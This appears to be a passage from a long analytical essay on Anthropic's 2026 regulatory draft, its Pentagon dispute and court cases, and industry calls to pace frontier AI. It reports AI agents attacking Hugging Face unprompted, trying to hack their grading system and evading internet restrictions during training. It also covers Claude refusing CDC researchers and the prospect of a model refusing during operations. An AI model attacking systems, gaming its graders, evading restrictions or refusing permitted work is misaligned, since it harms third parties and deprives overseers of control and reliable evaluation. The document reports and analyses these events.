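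Anthropic likely wanted the high bar because it feared the Trump administration. The Pentagon had stopped using its products in February, and in June the government made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) noted after the suspension that nobody had settled who should make such decisions or what evidence they required. A company in that position has good reason to want a judge involved. But the draft also let the judge weigh harm to the developer without requiring the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available, so it protects Anthropic from justified orders as well as unfair ones.

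This differs from the capture that Sacks described in 2025. A high bar for blocking models protects OpenAI, Meta and any start-up as much as Anthropic, so it does little to keep competitors out. It is closer to the broader meaning of capture, because the whole industry would gain protection from government, partly at the public's expense.

Sacks also objected to the draft, saying its lower threshold for frontier models would affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. If the bill kept the June limits on revenue and research spending, most start-ups would be exempt. Wiener, by contrast, complained that the draft did too little to protect the public.

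On 18 October Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to change it. He said the company would reconsider the risk thresholds and propose requirements for evaluators, including ways to stop labs from seeking out lenient ones. He defended court approval as a guard against abuse, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government could never use its power. On 30 November Amodei asked for federal minimum standards that states could exceed, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. The company had changed its position in response to critics, although it had first offered Congress the weaker version.

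### Calvin's criticism and Amodei's reply

Calvin had opposed OpenAI over SB 53, so he was hard to dismiss as an ally of a rival lab. He said he was "viscerally angry" at parts of Anthropic's draft, in remarks reproduced in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He objected mainly that the bill took away states' powers to stop dangerous models and made the remaining federal power very hard to use. Commerce would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. He thought the bill would leave people less protected than they are under existing law.

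Calvin then listed nine actions that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic was. In a long reply, Amodei called the criticism constructive and agreed that some of the examples were mistakes, but said that many of the others followed from Anthropic's strategy of influencing the industry from the frontier. The table is based on thezvi's summary of their exchange.

| Calvin's example | Amodei's answer |
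|---|---|
| 1. A team designing Anthropic's own chips | Ordinary business, begun before his call to slow the frontier |
| 2. Deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| 3. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks | The same |
| 4. Heavy spending on computing power to speed up AI research | The same |
| 5. The revised RSP dropped the promise to pause alone | The company needed flexibility |
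| 6. A weaker compliance framework had no binding rules on internal use of models | The company needed flexibility |
| 7. A letter to Congress blamed hacking by Claude on a faulty test setup | The company could have handled this better |
| 8. A comment that "you can't do safety from second place" | The company could have handled this better |
| 9. The draft federal bill | The company could have handled this better |

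The first answer is only partly convincing. Anthropic was not hypocritical to start a chip team before calling for a slower race, but it could have changed its plans afterwards. Its use of Claude to speed up AI research is especially hard to separate from the race, because automated research was one of the dangers Amodei had asked the government to regulate.

Amodei replied with his own list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political support in the past year. The company had supported SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Its filters against biological weapons blocked so many harmless questions that biologists joked about them and competitors used them as a selling point. It had its first Mythos-class models in February but waited until June to release them generally, offering them first to selected partners for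 cyberdefence. Amodei thought the delay had probably used up much of a lead of several months.

He also cited his public call for a power to block models, his support for chip export controls and the company's dispute with the government in February. Anthropic had refused to sell its services to companies under Chinese control, including those operating through other countries. Finally, he mentioned its long public reports on risk and its recent contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

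Amodei accepted that one could suggest a hidden motive for each decision. The blogger agreed that the decisions had been expensive but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. Even so, the biological filters are hard to explain as advertising, since they annoyed customers in a field that Amodei cared about personally.

Most of Amodei's examples are sacrifices that Anthropic chose and could later reverse, such as delaying a model or turning away Chinese customers. Calvin was more concerned with who could make Anthropic stop if it chose badly. Amodei's best answers to that concern were SB 53 and his call for the government to have the power to block models, but the draft bill would have replaced most of SB 53 and made the blocking power hard to use.

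## Export controls and the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's leaders believe democracies should build powerful AI first, which is partly why the company became an early supplier of AI to the US military. In February 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused, and within a week the department had declared the company a risk to national security.

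### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei explained the belief in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mostly about the good that AI could do for health, prosperity and peace. He saw no reason to expect that AI would favour democracy, because it would also improve propaganda and surveillance. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. The coalition would secure its own supply of chips, build quickly, and keep rivals from obtaining advanced chips or the machines that make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries accepted, the remaining autocracies would eventually do better to accept too than to keep competing.

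This argument resembles the case for taking part, but it concerns countries rather than companies. It assumes that a lead could bring something like Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

Such a coalition could apply pressure through chips, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones and nearly all of them are in the United States or friendly countries. Washington began restricting sales to China in 2022. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, many commentators concluded that the restrictions had failed. Amodei disagreed in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that when training gets cheaper, labs spend the savings on making smarter models, so they still want as many chips as they can get. He expected that building AI better than people at almost everything would take millions of chips. He thought two rival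 powers would have such AI if China could buy those chips, but that otherwise the United States and its allies would have it alone for a time and might make their lead permanent by using AI to build better AI.

Export controls also help Anthropic, because its Chinese competitors need the same chips. But they hurt Nvidia, the leading chip designer, which wanted to sell to China. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and two months later Amodei publicly criticised chip sales to China. That suggests he believes in the controls, though he probably guessed that Nvidia would not drop a customer as large as Anthropic over the criticism.

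The same strategy supports military sales, since a coalition that wants military superiority needs someone to supply the AI. Critics saw a contradiction in this, and The Decoder notes that some pointed to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, whose software helps the US immigration service track migrants.

### The objection that it feeds a race

The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the strategy "fundamentally flawed", whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He argued that nobody knows how to control AGI, so both sides would lose a race to build it, whichever finished first. In his view, the United States and China would each be safer if they stopped their own companies from building systems that nobody can control. Katzke and Futerman's warning about how a threatened rival would react also applies to the entente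 strategy.

Amodei in effect replied in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that withholding chips slows autocracies down by a few years, which democracies can use to build powerful AI more carefully. On this view, export controls make the race less dangerous because a leader can be cautious only when its rivals are well behind. Anthropic's revised scaling policy follows the same logic, since it requires a delay in only two situations, one of which is when the company has a significant lead.

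The reply is reasonable, but it works only if the leader does slow down. A government could equally use its margin to extend its lead, and no lab can make that choice for it. The left-wing magazine *Current Affairs* objected to the strategy for a related reason, calling Amodei's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic" and complaining that he was handing a terrible power to a military under Donald Trump's command.

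Amodei had partly anticipated this complaint. He wanted democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he asked for "bright red lines" against abuses at home. One of his worries about autonomous weapons was that a handful of people could command an army of drones, which would not refuse unlawful orders as human soldiers can. By the time he published this, his company had been arguing with the Pentagon about those uses for months.

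### The contract and the two restrictions

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out facts that the two sides mostly did not contest. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

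Anthropic let the military do more with Claude than its ordinary customers could. By January 2026 the terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that cites Al Jazeera, says the military reportedly used Claude that month in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. But the terms had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person deciding. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

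In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new platform for the department's staff. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI services contract. His order made it harder to grant one company an exception.

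Amodei defended the restrictions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he mainly argued that AI makes possible what existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency may lawfully buy more records of people's movements than its staff could ever read, and an AI system could combine them into a profile of every citizen. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

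### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since designating the company a risk implies that Claude endangers national security, while compelling it to supply Claude implies that national security depends on it.

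On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth then wrote that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have cut the company off from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it computing power and also work for the military. Hegseth also accused Anthropic of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism, and claimed its true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

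The department wrote down its reasons afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. In it, Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March under two laws. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said "I think we are very close here", which makes it hard to believe that he considered Amodei a likely saboteur.

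### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. According to the extract OpenAI published, the department could use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy already required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added firmer wording against domestic surveillance, and Altman admitted that the company had rushed.

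In a staff memo published by The Information, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" and said much of what OpenAI and the department were saying was "just straight up lies". He also wrote that the department disliked Anthropic for not supporting Trump and for supporting AI regulation. The memo shows considerable anger at a competitor. It also matches what he had told the public and the department about the two restrictions, so this private record contains no sign that he was using them as a pretext.

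In July OpenAI published principles under which its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI added that companies should help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone". Its limits cover the subjects of Anthropic's two restrictions and more. Whether the department conceded anything by accepting them depends on whether they go further than the law. If they do, it accepted from OpenAI much of what it had punished Anthropic for requesting.

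OpenAI may have gained influence by staying, as supporters of taking part would predict. It also took over business that Anthropic had just lost for refusing to concede, which made it easier for the department to do without Anthropic.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. The case before Lin concerned section 3252 of the military procurement code. The other concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), under which companies file challenges directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

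Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She noted that the department had stopped claiming Anthropic could access a model already in military use, and now argued that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. But the department conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic. Lin found that the government had acted to "make a public example" of the company for criticising it, which violated the constitutional right to free speech. She also noted that in April, weeks after the designation, the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

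The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1.

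The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how the majority reached this result without rejecting Lin's reading of section 3252. That statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while FASCSA refers to "any person". The majority concluded that a supplier could be a risk under FASCSA without meaning any harm. It considered it enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA required malice too.

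| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Skipped procedures | Serious enough to matter | Harmless |
| Result | Designation and wider bans struck down | Designation upheld |

The courts also interpreted the same incidents differently. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had found that these researchers were using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had helped fix the problem. The majority also cited an objection by Anthropic to a possible military operation. According to Lin, an unnamed executive had asked a software vendor a question, and Amodei then told the department that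 Anthropic had no objection. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, criticises the majority for counting refusals that Anthropic had already resolved.

Lin's finding on motive is better supported, because Hegseth's post and Michael's memo both complained about Anthropic's tone and public statements. The majority was right that the dispute would not have begun without the refusal. But a refusal alone would normally lead only to the end of a contract, and the government went much further.

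Both rulings are in force because each applies to a different designation. Lin's permanent injunction blocks both the ban across all agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. The department can still exclude Claude from its own contracts under FASCSA and tell its contractors to remove it from their military work, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

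On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

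### Who decides how the military uses AI

Hegseth held that the president and the American people decide what their armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can limit one, but none of them chose Amodei. If every supplier set its own limits, officers would have to learn the terms of service of each program they used. Michael also testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a restriction. Lin described this as an offer of flexibility, but an officer with minutes to respond to an attack could well hear it as a request for a veto.

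*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank used Anthropic's own warnings against it, citing the company's statements about the threat frontier AI poses to the world in a brief to the D.C. Circuit. Someone who takes those statements seriously may well ask why a private company should decide how anyone uses such a technology.

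Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions. It claimed only the right not to sell a product for uses it considered unsafe or undemocratic. Its defenders included 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google who signed in their personal capacities. These employees had no obvious financial reason to help a competitor. Many of Anthropic's supporters worried less about Claude than about the government's power to ruin a company for disagreeing with it.

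The two principles are compatible as long as the government can buy elsewhere. It can decide which uses are lawful, the supplier can decline some of them, and the department can then find another supplier, as Lin said it was free to do. Hegseth said he had many others to choose from, so it is hard to see how Anthropic's refusal could have been a veto. His principle would be much stronger if one lab had unmatched AI, because its refusal would then decide the question for the whole country. Anthropic's founders have long thought that a lab might gain such a lead, so they need a better answer to Hegseth for that case than the one they gave in 2026.

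### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The contract itself was a small loss, worth at most $200 million over two years. That is $100 million a year, about 1.4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2025. The designation threatened far more revenue. Anthropic told Lin it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

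These estimates come from a company that had to prove harm to win its case. Lin's injunction then prevented much of the damage. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, published by the law firm Wiley, reports that the Justice Department also conceded in court that contractors could keep using Claude for non-military work. Anthropic did lose military business, though slowly. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the department was about to finish moving its classified work to other models.

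Anthropic also gained from the refusal. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store within days, and people who had distrusted the company for selling to the military had a reason to think better of it. Its record listing in November raised $81.3 billion. Anthropic might have done as well without the dispute, but the dispute did not ruin it. But the day after the listing, with the share price falling, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two restrictions Lin described.

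The likely losses looked much larger beforehand. When Amodei refused on 26 February, he had known for two days that Hegseth might cut Anthropic off from the government and all its military contractors. He could not count on a judge stopping this, and he could have accepted wording like OpenAI's. He also gave up access to the people who decide how the US military uses AI, though his strategy depended on such influence. Leaders whose interests always bent their judgement would probably have concluded they could do more good by keeping the contract. The refusal is therefore among the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders are willing to lose money and allies over a principle.

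Amodei was defending his company's say over how others use Claude when he refused the department's terms. Someone who wanted power over AI for its own sake might also have refused, but probably wouldn't have offered to help the department replace Claude with a competitor's model.

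## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

Anthropic's founders expected careful practices to spread from a leading lab to its competitors, and OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing in some circumstances. In the second half of 2026, leaders of both companies said publicly that AI was advancing too fast. By December both companies had held back some of their own work but were still competing.

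### Why a worried lab may refuse to stop alone

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how AI agents had come to write much of the company's code, and warned that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control. Anthropic said slowing down would be good, but added that if a slowdown "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically, it could leave everyone less safe", a passage quoted in Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*.

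Anthropic had made much the same argument in February, when it dropped its promise to pause. Recursive self-improvement strengthens this argument. When AI does much of the research, the lab with the best model also has the best research tool, so a small lead can grow quickly. A lab that fears recursive self-improvement therefore has a reason to keep up as well as a reason to slow down.

The strength of this argument depends on who the rivals are. If the lab that takes the lead is nearly as careful, the world loses little. A rival that advances by copying the leader's models will slow down when the leader does.

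Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to players in a game where each does best by racing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. In such a game, players have no reason to keep their promises without enforcement. But a lab that really believes the race could kill everyone should prefer a joint slowdown to winning. It would keep its promise if it could be sure the others were keeping theirs, so such labs most need a way to check on one another.

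A lab's lead also limits how long it can wait. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said in November that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. On these figures, one American lab could wait a few months at most before another overtook it, while all of them together could wait at least six months before a Chinese lab caught up.

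### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatures, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* later reported more than 1,290. The signatories included Amodei, Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

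The letter asked for the means to slow down and left open when anyone should use them. It did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. He thinks so many people signed because they didn't have to agree on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act.

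The letter carried little risk for the companies because it committed them to nothing. Signing may have been riskier for junior employees, judging by how many withheld their names. Altman said the same week that he had spoken to White House officials about the "need" to pace AI development.

### A resignation and an agreement

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI believed it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". According to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), his post had more than 150 million views within days. His main concern was recursive self-improvement, and he found it strange how little programming he still did while building frontier models.

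Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that work on the problem was not clearly on track to solve it. Davis quotes him in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*.

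Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, when few companies would want a senior employee to say this. Hubinger's post is therefore good evidence that some people building AI at Anthropic sincerely hold the fears the company describes in its essays. It is not evidence of whether they should be building it, and Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, yet one left and the other stayed.

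OpenAI's leaders were also becoming more open to a slowdown. Altman told employees that week that the company might slow down, perhaps together with other labs, though some might refuse. Pachocki wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to, and had also tried to hack the system grading their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take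 over the entire internet. He said that less serious incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

He also said he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. Studying their alignment, he said, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers can now see in current models what can go wrong, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This explanation is convenient for Anthropic, which used those three years to catch up with OpenAI, but it is consistent with the company's 2023 statement that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability.

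Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they can check how it trains its models and whether it keeps its promises. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working inside them in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify.

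Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The second needs government help, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The third is necessary because the year or two that Amodei wanted is longer than the six to twelve months by which he thinks American models lead Chinese ones. The United States would need either Chinese cooperation or a longer lead, and he asked for both. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and to stop its companies from stealing American models or training their own on those models' answers.

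### How other leaders replied

Altman agreed with Amodei within hours and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. This is a clear example of the race to the top, in which one lab makes a commitment and its competitors match it. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also expressed support.

Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow down, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not address Amodei's first concern, recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the labs whether or not they release the models.

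The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports a longer answer that Altman gave a few days later. He warned of two disasters: people losing control of the future to AI, and one person, company or country using AI to impose its views on everyone else. Sutskever and Brockman had raised the second worry in 2017, when they wrote of an "AGI dictatorship". Altman said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an argument that the work is safe, before any large round of reinforcement learning likely to make a model much more capable. He said that pacing meant accepting slower progress but not stopping, and that companies should begin without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption.

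Altman welcomed a federal framework in that answer. But at a conference on 15 September, he and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies would pace themselves safely without needing regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. OpenAI's policy chief said the same day that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and DeepMind for several weeks.

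The US and Chinese governments, whose support mattered most, did not want to help slow frontier AI. Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026) quotes Trump calling fears about AI "a hoax" and telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's state-run Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's continued support for chip controls made it easy for China to say this.

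### The White House accord and "second place"

On 29 September Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google signed a one-page accord with Trump. It commits AI developers to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and none of these commitments limits how fast a company may advance. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg called the accord a start.

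Outside the White House, Amodei repeated Trump's line that whoever wins AI wins, and added that "we can win safe". The administration had blacklisted his company, so he had good reason to be polite. Still, his talk of winning contrasted with his call seventeen days earlier for the industry to slow down.

The remark that "you can't do safety from second place" dates from the same period. It comes from Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic, which thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin attributes it to the company without naming a speaker, and says only that it came after the accord. Amodei did not dispute the quotation in his reply, but with so little context it is weak evidence of what the company's leaders believe.

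Taken literally, the remark would justify almost any amount of racing, since a lab would have to lead before it could do any good. Amodei's stated view is more moderate. In a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, but less powerfully. As an example of how it works, he wrote that when researchers accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A company can do this from second place if talented people want to work there. Amodei admitted that there was "a real tension", because a leading lab has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field.

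### What the companies held back

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if its safety and security were not good enough by then. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Security bears on Anthropic's argument about the least cautious actors because someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without Anthropic's precautions.

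Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop later ones, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Researchers can use the time to examine the model before it influences its successors. For the law, Amodei suggested starting with 60 to 90 days, as IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports. Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it wants for everyone, which fits its view that a lab can hold back less on its own than when its rivals do the same. The wait is also only a modest burden, because its researchers can keep using the previous model.

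OpenAI had paused work earlier, after security failures. According to its post *Path to Astra*, it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked this to an agent that had got around restrictions on its internet access during training. Brockman said the company had also paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint", according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

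| Company | What it held back | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run | Safety concerns after the Hugging Face attack | Weeks of training |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work | A "real competitive cost", with no figure given |
| Anthropic, announced in November | Main training of its next model, for at least six weeks | A higher safety standard | Six weeks of a lead measured in months, and the work of over 100 employees |
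| Anthropic, announced in November | General release of some advanced models, and full internal use of one | The released models had to meet a higher standard; tests of the internal one continued | Lost sales and slower research, with no figure given |
| Anthropic, from November | Use of each new frontier model to build successors, for 14 days | Time to examine the model | Probably small |

If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. This is a real sacrifice, and it is closer to what the founders had promised than OpenAI's pauses were, because no accident forced it on the company. But OpenAI's September pause went further because it stopped training already under way. Anthropic only delayed the start of a large run while smaller research projects continued, and it had released improved models on 9 November.

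The delay also limits what Anthropic's June argument can justify. If the company can wait six weeks alone without giving a reckless competitor the lead, then fear of the least cautious actors is a reason to avoid only long delays. How long it can wait depends on the size of its lead, so the company could tell the public how much of that lead it is willing to give up.

### Two proposals for binding limits

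Amodei still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he thought its benefits were great, and he believed companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei had not explained why he believed it or how he would find out if he was wrong. He also wanted Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every country joined it. That is a fair question because only the first of Amodei's three reasons depends on others continuing.

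Amodei wanted a law with mandatory risk assessments and testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. It would let regulators block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. This proposal was much stronger than the draft bill Anthropic had shown Congress weeks before, which had no licensing system for evaluators. He also wanted the law to require embedded evaluators, like those Anthropic had begun to admit. thezvi thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. If so, a law that specifies this access would be more useful than another promise.

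OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could be uncontrollable if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can still monitor their models, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

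OpenAI suggested measuring capability with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that gives each correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options. At a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, and a lower score means better prediction. The result depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens, so labs would have to agree on a common test. A model can also become more dangerous without predicting text any better, for instance when further training teaches it to act as an agent. This is presumably why OpenAI wants other tests as well.

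OpenAI said that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control by building it, and asked other labs to say the same. It did not say where the first threshold should be, so the proposal does not yet restrain OpenAI or anyone else. The company did begin to publish its progress in perplexity, which is information competitors would like to have. Altman wrote that limits were "not a natural position for me" in a post reproduced by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

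### Alarm as salesmanship

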